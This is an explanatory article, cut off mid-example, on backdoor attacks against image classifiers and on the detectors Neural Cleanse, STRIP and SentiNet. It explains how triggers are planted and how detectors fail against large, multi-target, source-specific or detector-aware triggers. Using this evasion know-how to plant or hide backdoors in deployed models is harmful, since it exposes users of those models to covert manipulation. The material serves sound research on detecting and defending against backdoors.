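# Backdoor attacks designed to evade trigger-based detection

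## What is a backdoor attack, and what makes a trigger strong?

In a backdoor attack, someone plants a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model during training and later activates it with a signal of their choosing, called the trigger. The trigger can be a sticker, a pattern of pixels, a slight warping of the image or, in text, a particular word. The model gives the output the attacker wants when the input contains the trigger, and otherwise performs about as well as a normally trained model. Most research on backdoor attacks concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list.

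*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the first demonstrations of backdoor attacks on deep neural networks to 2017. In early attacks, a tiny patch added to almost any picture forced the network to give the same answer every time. Researchers built detectors based on this conspicuous effect, and attackers then began to design triggers that don't produce it.

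### BadNets and the stop sign

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the standard form of the attack. Its main example was a traffic-sign recogniser that a self-driving car might use, trained on 8,612 images of US road signs in three classes: stop, speed-limit and warning signs.

An attacker copies a photograph of a stop sign, superimposes a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the sign, and changes the copy's label from "stop" to "speed limit". The attacker then adds the altered copy to the training data alongside the original. Training adjusts the network's weights to make its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The original photograph pushes the weights towards "stop" for a red octagon, and the copy pushes them towards "speed limit" for a red octagon with a yellow square. The two pictures differ only in the square, so the network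 can match both labels by treating the square as an exception. The attacker repeats this with many images and does not change the network's design.

The backdoored network labels an ordinary stop sign correctly, but if someone sticks a yellow note on the sign, the network labels it a speed-limit sign. Gu and his co-authors tested this with a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On test images, adding a yellow square made the network label 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. A small picture of a bomb did so for 94.2%, and a picture of a flower for 93.7%.

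The owner of such a network would have had trouble noticing the backdoor. Average accuracy on unmarked signs was 90.0% for a clean network and 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the three backdoored ones. The gap was larger for ordinary speed-limit signs, of which the network with the bomb trigger recognised only 76.3%, against 88.3% for the clean network. But a buyer with no clean network for comparison could not see that gap.

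The backdoor did leave a trace inside the network. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last layer that extracts visual features) that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. The backdoor also survived partial retraining. When the researchers adapted a backdoored network from US to Swedish signs, the new network classified 74.9% of clean images correctly but only 61.6% of images with the trigger. For a network adapted from one without a backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%.

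### Who the attacker is

In the stop-sign experiment, the attacker trained the network. According to the paper, this can happen when a user pays an outside company to train a network, or downloads a trained one and adapts it. Guo and his co-authors call this full control. The attacker can alter the data and the labels, change the learning rate, write a special loss function (the quantity that training minimises) or set weights by hand. But the network must have the architecture the user asked for and score well on validation images the user has kept back. Control over the loss function matters a good deal for evasion, because an attacker who knows which detector the user will run can train the network to pass it.

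An attacker who only supplies data has what Guo and colleagues call partial control, which is a weaker position. They might post poisoned images online and wait for someone to collect them. The victim chooses the architecture, runs the training and can inspect the images beforehand. Sometimes the attacker also sets the labels, as in BadNets, but a human inspector can easily catch a stop sign labelled "speed limit". In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class, so their labels still look correct.

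In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards body NIST (2025) considers clean-label attacks more realistic but notes that they typically need more poisoned samples. Even so, the clean-label attack in *Narcissus* (2022) altered only 0.05% of the training set. The attacker needed representative examples of the target class but no knowledge of the rest of the data.

Some attacks fit both positions. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) classes the BadNets patch as a data-poisoning attack because relabelled images are enough to plant it, even though the original paper assumed the attacker controlled the whole training process. It places several later attacks with faint or shifting triggers under outsourced training because they rely on a modified training procedure. Outsourcing in the broad sense is common. In an industry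 survey the paper cites, 48.1% of participants used weights from third parties.

Whatever access the attacker has during training, someone must later give the deployed model an input containing the trigger. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training and test data.

### Three measures

Papers on backdoors report three numbers. The first is the poisoning rate, the share of the training set that the attacker has altered. For example, if an attacker alters 500 of the 10,000 images used to train a ten-class classifier, the poisoning rate is 5%.

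The victim tests the finished model on 1,000 new images without a trigger, 100 from each class, and it classifies 930 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 93%. If a model without the backdoor would have classified 935 correctly, the backdoor has lowered clean accuracy by half a percentage point.

The attacker wants the model to classify every triggered image as "truck". To measure how often this works, a researcher stamps the trigger on the 900 test images that do not show trucks. The model classifies 855 of them as "truck", so the attack success rate is 95%.

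Papers measure attack success and poisoning ratio differently, which matters when comparing their results. Guo and his co-authors exclude the target class when measuring success, as the example does. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the whole test set in its formula. Trucks correctly classified as trucks then count as successes, so even a model without a backdoor would score about 10% in this example. Dunnett and colleagues define the poisoning ratio as poisoned images divided by clean ones, which here gives 500/9,500, or 5.3%, instead of the 5% obtained by dividing by all images. At low rates the difference is negligible.

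### One target class or several

The truck example is an all-to-one attack, because the trigger makes the model assign any picture to the same target class. Wang's conference talk *Neural Cleanse*, on the detector of that name, gives an example with road signs, in which the model classifies stop, yield and do-not-enter signs all as "speed limit" once they carry the trigger. The stop-sign attack in BadNets was narrower. It relabelled only stop signs, so it had one source class (the true class of the triggered picture) and one target class.

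BadNets also describes an all-to-all attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The researchers trained a network to classify any digit with a mark in the corner as the next digit, so a 3 became a 4 and a 7 became an 8. The attack worked on more than 99% of triggered images, and average accuracy on clean digits did not fall.

Both can be described by a function G, where G(y) is the class the attacker wants for a triggered input whose true class is y. In an all-to-one attack, G(y) is the same for every y. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) use "all-to-X" for attacks in which G takes X > 1 different values while the trigger stays the same. All-to-all is the case where X equals K, the number of classes. If the classes are numbered from 0 to K − 1, the usual all-to-all rule is G(y) = (y + 1) mod K,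 which moves each class to the next and the last back to the first. The attack succeeds on a triggered input only if the model classifies it as G(y), not as some other wrong class.

A backdoor is harder to plant when it has more target classes. The same team poisoned 0.2% of the training data in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The all-to-one attack succeeded on 87.8% of triggered images, and the version with ten target classes succeeded on 43.8%. An attacker who can poison only a few images therefore has a reason to prefer one target class, and so to use the kind of trigger that most detectors are designed to find.

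### Four properties of a strong trigger

A strong trigger is small, works on inputs of any class, overrides their other features and makes the model predict one target class. These four properties often occur together, but an attacker can remove them separately, and different detectors depend on different ones.

A small trigger changes little of the input. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) compares the trigger to a "shortcut" from the true label to the target label. Getting a clean model to classify a cat as a truck takes a substantial change to the picture, but changing a few pixels may be enough with a backdoored model. A common measure of trigger size is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. A trigger with a large L1 norm can still be hard to see, because a faint pattern spread over the whole image may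 add up to more than a bright square in the corner.

Triggers also differ in how many source classes they work on. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, separates class-agnostic triggers, which work on inputs from any class, from class-specific ones, which work only on classes the attacker has selected. Attackers can choose any number of source classes, from one to all except the target. For visible triggers, the subject matter of the images may limit this choice. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) points out that it is hard to find an object that looks innocent in pictures of every class. Glasses, for example, look normal on a face but not on a lorry. The paper concludes that a good defence should assume nothing about the number of source classes.

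A dominant trigger determines the model's prediction almost regardless of the rest of the input. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) illustrates this with a sentence in which one inserted word is the trigger. Replacing other words in that sentence doesn't change the predicted class as long as the trigger word remains, whereas replacing words in an ordinary sentence may well change it.

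The last property is a single target class, meaning that every successful use of the trigger produces the same output. If a defender collects the errors that the trigger causes, that one label stands out from the others.

These properties are not fully independent. In the MNIST attack, the trigger could be a single bright pixel, and it worked on all ten digits. But to turn a 3 into a 4 and a 7 into an 8, the network still has to recognise the digit, so the trigger cannot override the other features. Using several target classes therefore makes the trigger much less dominant. Restricting the trigger to certain source classes has the same effect, because the network must then identify the class before it responds to the trigger. Size is less tied to the other properties, since a pattern blended faintly over the entire picture can still send every class to one target.

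Strength in this sense also differs from intensity. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) uses "trigger strength" to mean the magnitude of the pattern, and finds that even without a detector, attack success rises with magnitude only up to a point and then declines. Clean accuracy increases with the magnitude used in training. The mathematical analysis covers simple linear classifiers on idealised data, but experiments with ResNet-18, a common image network, showed the same qualitative behaviour.

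### Where a detector can act

A defender can look for a backdoor in three places, and which of them are available depends on whether the attacker supplies data or a model.

Whoever trains the model can inspect the training data and try to filter out poisoned samples before or during training. This works against an attacker who only contributed images. A user who has bought or downloaded a finished network usually cannot do this, because the supplier, who may be the attacker, kept the data.

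That user can examine the finished model. Some methods need access to the weights and internal activations, while others only submit inputs and read the outputs. Many also need a small set of clean images. The detector in *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, searches the finished model for a pattern that acts like a trigger. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) states the premise behind this search, which is that an abnormally small change will send all samples to the attacker's label. Under this premise, the trigger is small, works on every source class and has a single target class.

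The remaining place to look for an attack is the input at run time. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) disturbs each incoming image and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously constant, which tests for dominance. SentiNet is another run-time detector. Such a detector has to be fast, because it runs on every input, and it has to let nearly all clean inputs through, because even a low rate of false alarms adds up over a day of traffic. Its advantage over inspecting a finished model is that the actual trigger is in the image when the attack comes, whereas someone who inspects a model beforehand must find the trigger without having seen an example of it.

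## How does Neural Cleanse look for a trigger, and when does it fail?

Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) was one of the first tools for checking whether a trained image classifier contains a backdoor. The user needs the model, some correctly labelled clean images and a graphics card. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign images from all other classes to that class. If one class needs a far smaller change than the rest, it reports a backdoor targeting that class.

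This kind of search, known as trigger inversion, doesn't require anyone to know what a particular neuron does. The team turned to it after failing to find backdoors by looking inside the network. *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems* (Yao, 2020), a dissertation by one of the co-authors, describes how they first removed neurons that stayed quiet on clean images, hoping these served the backdoor. In a traffic-sign model, removing 78.1% of the neurons in one layer cut clean accuracy to 60.4%, but the trigger still worked more than 82% of the time. They also looked for weights that pointed to the target class, which worked for a digit recogniser but not for the traffic-sign model.

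### Searching for the smallest trigger

The program describes a candidate trigger with two sets of numbers. The pattern Δ holds a colour for every pixel. The mask m holds a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original picture x. The altered picture x′ is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

calculated pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the picture stays as it was, where m is 1 the pattern covers it completely, and at 0.5 the two mix equally.

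To test a class t, the program looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · ‖m‖₁

over the clean images. Here f is the model and ℓ is the classification loss, which is small when the model confidently assigns the altered picture to t. The term ‖m‖₁ is the L1 norm of the mask, here simply the sum of its values. A solid 4×4 sticker has a norm of 16, and a pattern mixed in at 10% over a whole 32×32 picture has a norm of about 102.

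λ sets how heavily the search penalizes large triggers. If λ is too low, the search returns a needlessly large trigger, and if it is too high, the search returns a tiny one that doesn't work. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the clean images. The search uses gradient descent, as network training does, but it changes the mask and pattern while the weights stay fixed.

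The attacker's trigger makes the model classify pictures of every class as the target class, so the smallest trigger for that class can't be larger than the attacker's. Wang and colleagues expect the other classes to need much larger changes, but how much larger varies between models and has to be measured.

### The anomaly index

After searching every class, the program has one norm per class and must decide whether the smallest is unusual. The standard deviation is a poor yardstick for this, because an extreme value inflates it. Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead. It finds the median norm, measures how far each norm lies from it, and takes the median of those distances. The anomaly index of a class is then

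index = |norm − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation when the values are normally distributed. The program flags a class if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median. It ignores unusually large norms because they only mean a class is hard to reach.

Suppose a ten-class model has a backdoor with the target class "truck". The search gives a norm of 20 for "truck" and 90, 95, 98, 100, 100, 102, 104, 106 and 110 for the other classes. The median norm is 100. The distances from the median are 80 for "truck" and 10, 5, 2, 0, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 10 for the rest. The median of all ten distances is 4.5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 6.67, so "truck" has an index of 80/6.67, or about 12. The next smallest norm, 90, has an index of 1.5, and the program flags only "truck".

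Now suppose the attacker has planted six backdoors, each with its own trigger and target class. The norms are 20, 21, 22, 23, 24 and 25 for the six target classes and 98, 100, 102 and 104 for the others. The median drops to 24.5 and the scaled MAD is 5.9. The class with a norm of 20 has an index of only 0.76. The four classes without a backdoor have indices above 12, but the program ignores them because their norms are large. It therefore reports that the model is clean, even though it found six small triggers.

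The index also fails for any model with two classes, as *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* proves. The median of two norms is halfway between them, so both norms are equally far from it and the MAD equals that distance. The index is therefore always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, and Neural Cleanse can never flag such a model.

### What the 2019 tests found

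Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They made four with the BadNets method, poisoning 10% to 20% of the training images with a white square in the bottom right corner. One of these recognised MNIST digits, one recognised German road signs from the GTSRB dataset, and two recognised faces. The other two models, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, came from the creators of the Trojan Attack, which uses a trigger designed to strongly activate chosen neurons and needs no access to the original training data. These two triggers covered 7% of the image.

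All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and the matching clean models all stayed below 2. Running the search on half of the test images instead of the training images gave the same result.

| Model | Classes | Norm of the attacker's trigger | Norm of the reconstructed trigger | Attack success before repair | Attack success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 99.9% | 0.6% |
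| GTSRB | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 97.4% | 0.1% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 97.2% | 6.7% |
| PubFig (faces) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 97.0% | 6.1% |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 99.9% | 3.7% |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 97.6% | 0.0% |

In the four BadNets models, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same corner as the real one and looked roughly like it. In the two Trojan models, it appeared elsewhere and was six to eleven times smaller than the real one. The search only has to find some pattern that activates the backdoor, and a model may respond to many patterns besides the attacker's own. Later attacks such as GRASP and BELT try to stop the model from responding to these other patterns.

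The repair figures in the table come from a step called unlearning. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the clean training data (all of it for PubFig, which is small), stamped the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of those images, kept the correct labels, and trained the model on this set for one pass. The largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.6 percentage points, on GTSRB. Retraining on clean images alone left attack success above 93% in all four BadNets models, so repairing those models depended on the reconstructed trigger. In the Trojan models, the same retraining cut attack success to 10.9% and 0%.

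Neural Cleanse also tested removing the neurons that the reconstructed trigger activated most. In the GTSRB model, removing 30% of the neurons in one layer brought attack success close to zero and lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. In the Trojan Square model, the same kind of removal cut the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A user has only the reconstructed trigger to test with, so they would have concluded that the repair had mostly worked.

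A filter for incoming images checked the same neurons for signs of a trigger. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it missed fewer than 2% of triggered images for the BadNets models, but 4.3% and 28.5% for the two Trojan models.

Searching every class in the YouTube Face model took 5.2 hours, or 14.6 seconds per class, and the researchers estimated that the more complicated Trojan models would take up to 17 days. They cut the time by stopping most searches early and finishing only those for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones. This took 1.3 hours for YouTube Face and still found the target class.

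### Size, target classes and source classes

Wang and colleagues also tested Neural Cleanse on backdoors that violate its assumptions, including those with large triggers, many target classes, or triggers that work only on certain source classes.

Neural Cleanse tested the effect of trigger size by gradually enlarging the white square in the GTSRB model. Once the square grew beyond 14×14 pixels, about 19% of the image, the reconstructed trigger's norm was similar to those of the other classes and the anomaly index fell below 2. The limit was 18% of the image for MNIST and 39% for YouTube Face. The limit depends on how much change the other classes require, which tends to be more when a model has many classes. Neural Cleanse still detected the backdoor in all four BadNets models when randomly coloured pixels replaced the white square.

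Wang and colleagues note that people can spot a large trigger more easily. That helps less when the trigger is an ordinary object such as a bandana, which covers much of a face but may not look suspicious. Yao later tested face-recognition models with six physical triggers, including sunglasses, a bandana, a sticker and face tattoos. Neural Cleanse detected only the outline tattoo, which changed the image least.

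A trigger that people can't see may still be small enough for Neural Cleanse to detect. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) describes triggers designed to escape human notice, and Neural Cleanse detected the three kinds that worked on all classes. The paper's explanation is that the shortcut to the target class remained much shorter than the routes to other classes.

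Wang and colleagues tested models with several target classes, each with its own trigger, as in the six-backdoor example. Detection worked with up to 3 of 10 classes backdoored in MNIST, 24 of 65 in PubFig and 375 of 1,283 in YouTube Face. In GTSRB it became very difficult beyond 8 of 43, or 19%. In the invented example, the index would work until half the classes had backdoors. Detection fails sooner in real models, probably because the norms of their ordinary classes vary much more, which makes the MAD larger to begin with.

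In these tests, the search still reconstructed the correct trigger for every target class, and a person could have recognised the triggers by looking at them. When all 43 GTSRB classes had backdoors, unlearning all the reconstructed triggers reduced average attack success to 2.8%. An all-to-X attack is harder for the method because the search may find no small pattern that sends every input to one class.

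Several triggers can also share a target class. The researchers planted nine white squares in different positions in the GTSRB model, all with the same target. One round of detection and repair found and removed only one trigger, but three rounds brought the success rates of all nine below 5%.

The standard search can also miss a small trigger that works only on certain source classes, such as stop signs, because it looks for a pattern that works on everything. Wang and colleagues proposed searching each pair of source and target classes separately, and this worked for a single pair in MNIST. But it multiplies the computation by the number of classes, so the 5.2-hour search of the YouTube Face model would take about nine months on the same card. They suggested a divide-and-conquer method that would reduce the extra computation but left its evaluation for later.

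### False alarms on clean models

Other researchers found the threshold of 2 less reliable. In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021) trained ten clean traffic-sign models on GTSRB using MobileNet, a compact image network. Neural Cleanse flagged six of them as backdoored.

The number of classes may explain some of the false alarms. If the norms followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of ordinary classes would fall far enough below the median to be flagged by chance. A clean model with 43 classes would then have roughly a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the classes are independent. The YouTube Face model, with 1,283 classes, would have about 29 falsely flagged classes, and Wang and colleagues flagged 23. These estimates are rough because real norms aren't normally distributed, and Trojan Square had only one falsely flagged class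 out of 2,622. Wang and colleagues considered such mistakes harmless because unlearning the extra triggers lowered accuracy by less than one point, but a false alarm matters more to someone deciding whether to reject a supplier's model.

A clean class can also have a small trigger of its own. Tao, Shen and colleagues call this a natural backdoor in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*. For example, if one person wears distinctive glasses in every training photograph, a face recogniser may identify anyone wearing those glasses as that person. In a CIFAR-10 example from *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse reconstructed a pattern resembling an aeroplane, and adding it to pictures made the model classify them as aeroplanes. The same paper connects the problem to universal adversarial perturbations, patterns that mislead an ordinary model on many different images.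 An attacker looking for such a pattern optimises the same loss as Neural Cleanse, so finding a trigger does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

Tian and colleagues avoided the fixed threshold by measuring how well the index ranked models. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model has a higher index than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 0.5. For ordinary backdoors the AUC ranged from 0.8 to 1.0, and it was 0.84 for the traffic-sign MobileNets that produced the false alarms, so the index usually ranked backdoored models above clean ones even where the threshold was wrong. Yao acknowledges that the threshold might need adjusting for a new system, but this requires a collection of models known to be clean, which a user who has downloaded a single network rarely has.

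### When the search misses the trigger

A backdoor can meet all the method's assumptions and still escape detection if gradient descent doesn't find the small trigger. *Towards A Critical Evaluation* tested four large networks on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, using a fixed patch covering 3.5% of the image as the trigger. Neural Cleanse separated the clean model from the backdoored one in only one of the eight cases, the 19-layer network VGG19 trained on CIFAR-10. It flagged both models in two cases and neither in the other five. The difference between clean and backdoored models shrank as the networks became deeper, possibly because deeper networks use more abstract features that are harder to reconstruct from pixels. Even so, Neural Cleanse was the most robust of the three detectors tested.

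Results on smaller networks are better but uneven. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), Neural Cleanse detected most ordinary backdoors, particularly in VGG16 and ResNet-18 models, but became unstable in some cases when the trigger's size, shape or pattern changed. *TABOR* (2019) reports that detection failed almost completely when the trigger's size, shape and location varied. Neural Cleanse had worked on triangle and checkerboard triggers in Wang and colleagues' tests on GTSRB, so a good result on one model and one kind of patch is weak evidence about others.

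Tao and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the formula m · Δ, which makes the effect on a pixel depend on the product of its mask and pattern values. The search has to adjust both at once, which creates many local optima, solutions that no small adjustment improves even though a much better one exists. Neural Cleanse often settles on a mask with many small values spread across the picture. Each value contributes little to the attack, but removing many of them makes the trigger fail.

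Tao and colleagues demonstrated this on a clean CIFAR-10 model by searching for a pattern that would make the model classify aeroplanes as dogs. Neural Cleanse's pattern changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels and worked on 66% of the test pictures. Their own method's pattern changed 39 pixels and worked on 83%.

### Later versions of the search

TABOR, published in the same year as Neural Cleanse, keeps Neural Cleanse's search but adds more penalties to steer it towards plausible triggers. It then scores the quality of each reconstructed trigger to reduce false alarms. DeepInspect, which Tian and colleagues describe as following a similar strategy, produces candidate triggers with a generative network.

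Tao and colleagues removed the mask. Their program gives each pixel two adjustable numbers, one for increasing its value and one for decreasing it. An S-shaped function converts each number into a change between zero and the maximum. Because the curve is flat near zero change, pixels that contribute little can settle there. A single curve covering both directions would be steepest at zero change, so the search would tend to push pixels away from it. The program then minimises the classification loss plus a penalty on the total change, much as Neural Cleanse does.

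The improvement was large on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Across eight pairs of classes in a clean model, the new method found triggers of 432 to 822 pixels that worked on 62% of unseen pictures on average. Neural Cleanse needed more than 25,000 pixels, and its triggers worked on 42%. Because the model had no backdoor, the result also shows that a better search finds smaller triggers for ordinary classes. A better search therefore helps detection only if it shrinks the trigger for the target class more than the others.

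Tao and colleagues ran both Neural Cleanse and the new search on the four backdoored models released with WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole image instead of adding a patch. Neural Cleanse gave indices between 1.03 and 1.74 and missed all four, while the new search gave 2.25 to 3.15 and detected them all. The models had apparently learned to respond to simple features such as curly lines, which a small pattern could reproduce without warping the picture. Tao and colleagues report similar results for a blind backdoor attack, which trains the model against triggers that existing scanners have reconstructed, and for an invisible attack from the 2019 steganography paper. The latter result seems to conflict with that paper, which found that Neural Cleanse detected its universal triggers, but the two results may come from different variants of the attack.

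The gain was smaller for K-Arm, a scanner built on Neural Cleanse. Tao and colleagues tested it on 300 clean and backdoored models from TrojAI, a detection competition run by NIST. K-Arm's accuracy was already close to 90%, and replacing its search with theirs raised accuracy by 2%.

These methods still look for one exceptionally small trigger. A better search can find a small trigger that gradient descent would miss, but not if the attack has left none. Researchers also still use the original procedure as a baseline. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) runs it with an added penalty that favours smooth masks, and ranks the classes by how far their mask sizes fall below the median.

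## How do STRIP and SentiNet recognise an input that carries a trigger?

Unlike Neural Cleanse, STRIP and SentiNet check each image as it reaches a deployed model. Both test whether something in the image decides the prediction regardless of the rest of the image. STRIP mixes other images into the suspect one and measures how certain the model remains. SentiNet cuts out the part of the image that drove the prediction, pastes it onto other images, and counts how many the model assigns to the same class.

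### Blending and entropy

STRIP requires the model's output probabilities and a set of clean images, which don't have to be labelled. For each input image, it draws N of the clean images at random and blends each one with the input.

Gao and colleagues illustrate STRIP with handwritten digits. They trained a model to read any digit with a small square in the corner as a 7. When they blended an unmarked 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 in turn, the predictions varied widely. When the 8 carried the square, the model predicted 7 for every blend.

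STRIP turns this into a number using Shannon entropy, which measures how widely a prediction spreads over the classes. For the nth blend, the entropy is

Hₙ = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

where yᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i and the sum runs over all classes. The score of the incoming image is the average over all N blends:

H = (1/N) Σ Hₙ

A low score means that the model stayed certain despite the blending, and STRIP flags the image.

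Suppose a ten-class model gives one blend a probability of 0.99 for "truck" and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among the other nine classes. The entropy is about 0.11 bits. If the model spreads its prediction evenly over four classes, the entropy is 2 bits. The maximum for ten classes is 3.32 bits. A triggered image whose blends all produce predictions like the first has an average entropy of about 0.11 bits, while a clean image whose blends are split equally between the two kinds of prediction averages about 1.06 bits.

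Gao and colleagues describe the score as the randomness of the predicted classes, but it measures only how certain each prediction is, not whether predictions differ between blends. If a trigger made the model answer "truck" for half the blends and "ship" for the other half, each time with a probability of 0.99, the score would still be 0.11 and STRIP would flag the image. A trigger with several target classes therefore evades STRIP only if blending also makes individual predictions uncertain between those classes. That may well happen when the target depends on the image's true class, because a blend of a cat and a lorry has no clear class.

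The same property can cause false alarms. If the model confidently recognises one of the two pictures in every blend, a clean image gets a low score too. This seems close to what happens on MNIST, where clean digits scored 0.196 bits on average, roughly the entropy of a prediction made with 98% confidence. Clean CIFAR-10 images scored about 1 bit.

### Setting the threshold

The user has no triggered images to calibrate the detector with, so the threshold has to come from clean ones. The user first chooses a false rejection rate, the share of clean images that STRIP may wrongly flag. They then score a set of clean images, calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores, and assume that the scores follow a normal distribution. For a false rejection rate of 1%, the threshold is

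μ − 2.33σ

For one CIFAR-10 model, the mean was 0.97 and the standard deviation 0.30, which gives a threshold of 0.27, though Gao and colleagues report 0.28. Each model gets its own threshold this way, so the user doesn't need other models for comparison.

The false acceptance rate is the share of triggered images that score above the threshold and pass unnoticed. Gao and colleagues measured it on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images per model, with 100 blends for each image. At a false rejection rate of 1%, the results were:

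| Dataset | Trigger | Mean score of clean images | Threshold | Triggered images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST | Heart, resized to the whole image | 0.189 | 0.024 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pattern | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large pattern | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB | Small pattern | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

The paper's result for the MNIST square contradicts its claim that a 1% false rejection rate always keeps misses below 1%. Getting below 1% for that trigger required a false rejection rate of 3%, which reduced misses to 0.75%. On CIFAR-10, the scores of clean and triggered images did not overlap. With the small pattern, the lowest clean score was 0.029 bits, and the highest triggered score was below 0.00000001.

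A less accurate model makes detection slightly harder. On a shallow CIFAR-10 network with about 70% clean accuracy, STRIP missed 0.6% of triggered images at a false rejection rate of 1%. Gao and colleagues found that most of the triggered images STRIP missed also failed to activate the backdoor, so such misses often do little harm.

### How STRIP handles other triggers

Trigger size affects STRIP much less than it affects Neural Cleanse. In one test, the trigger was a Hello Kitty picture laid over the entire image at 70% transparency. It worked on 99.98% of images, and STRIP could still separate every triggered image from every clean one. But the margin was tiny, with the highest triggered score at 0.0024 bits and the lowest clean score at 0.0035. STRIP did much worse in later tests on other image-wide triggers.

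Transparency alone didn't hide a small patch from STRIP. When Gao and colleagues made the patch 90% transparent, STRIP missed only 0.1% of triggered images at a false rejection rate of 0.5%.

The STRIP paper also tests a model with ten triggers, each with its own target class. This defeats Neural Cleanse's anomaly index, but STRIP checks each image separately, so the other nine triggers don't affect it. It missed none of the triggered images for most target classes and 0.1% for the worst one.

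Gao and colleagues then designed an adaptive attack, which takes the detector into account. They added blends of triggered images with random labels to the training data to make the model uncertain about them. The trigger still worked on 99.95% of images, and the entropy scores of clean and triggered images became similar. But the clean images scored above 3 bits, close to the maximum, and their scores no longer followed a normal distribution. A user would notice this when setting the threshold. This check relies on the change in clean images' scores, so it would not catch an attack that raised the entropy of triggered images without changing that of clean ones.

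How long the check takes depends on the number of blends. On GTSRB, ten were enough, and checking an image took 6.1 milliseconds on top of the 4.6 the model needed for its prediction. Guo and colleagues report a much longer time in their 2021 overview, more than six times the model's running time.

STRIP doesn't use the network's internals, so it can be adapted to other kinds of input, such as text, where random words are replaced. The follow-up paper, *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, calls this broader version STRIP-ViTA, though later papers often cite it as STRIP.

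### Finding the region that drives a prediction

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) is designed to detect any small object that makes a model misclassify many different images. Such objects include backdoor triggers and also adversarial patches, which are stickers computed to fool a model that nobody has tampered with.

SentiNet first looks for the object with Grad-CAM, a technique that draws a coarse heatmap of the parts of an image that matter for a given class. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced it as a way of explaining a network's predictions to people. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which records where in the picture some feature occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score for class c responds to small changes in each feature map Aᵏ. Averaging this response over the grid gives the map a weight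 αₖ, and the heatmap is the weighted sum

L = ReLU(Σ αₖ Aᵏ)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the heatmap shows only areas that raise the score for c. SentiNet keeps the areas where the heatmap exceeds 15% of its maximum.

On a photograph of a face with a trigger sticker, this region may include both the sticker and the face. To separate them, SentiNet divides the picture into segments, classifies each one on its own, and notes the two most confident classes other than the original prediction. It draws a heatmap for each class and subtracts it from the original region. If the model classifies one of the segments as the real person, the subtraction removes the face and leaves the sticker. SentiNet tests both the reduced regions and the original.

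### The paste test

The program pastes each region onto a set of clean images, 100 in the published experiments, and counts how many the model assigns to the class it gave the suspect image. Chou and colleagues call these images "fooled". The 2021 overview describes the count as the number of images whose class changes, but the algorithm in the SentiNet paper excludes images that change to any other class. The two counts are nearly the same for a trigger with one target class, but they could differ widely for a trigger with several.

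A large region changes predictions simply by covering most of the image underneath. SentiNet therefore fills the same region with an inert pattern such as random noise, pastes it onto the clean images, and records the model's average confidence. Confidence stays high when the region is small, because the content of each image is still visible, and falls when the region is large.

As an invented example, take three regions and 100 clean images:

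- A trigger covers 4% of the picture. The model assigns 94 of the images to "truck" when the trigger is pasted on, and its average confidence with noise in the same place is 0.90.
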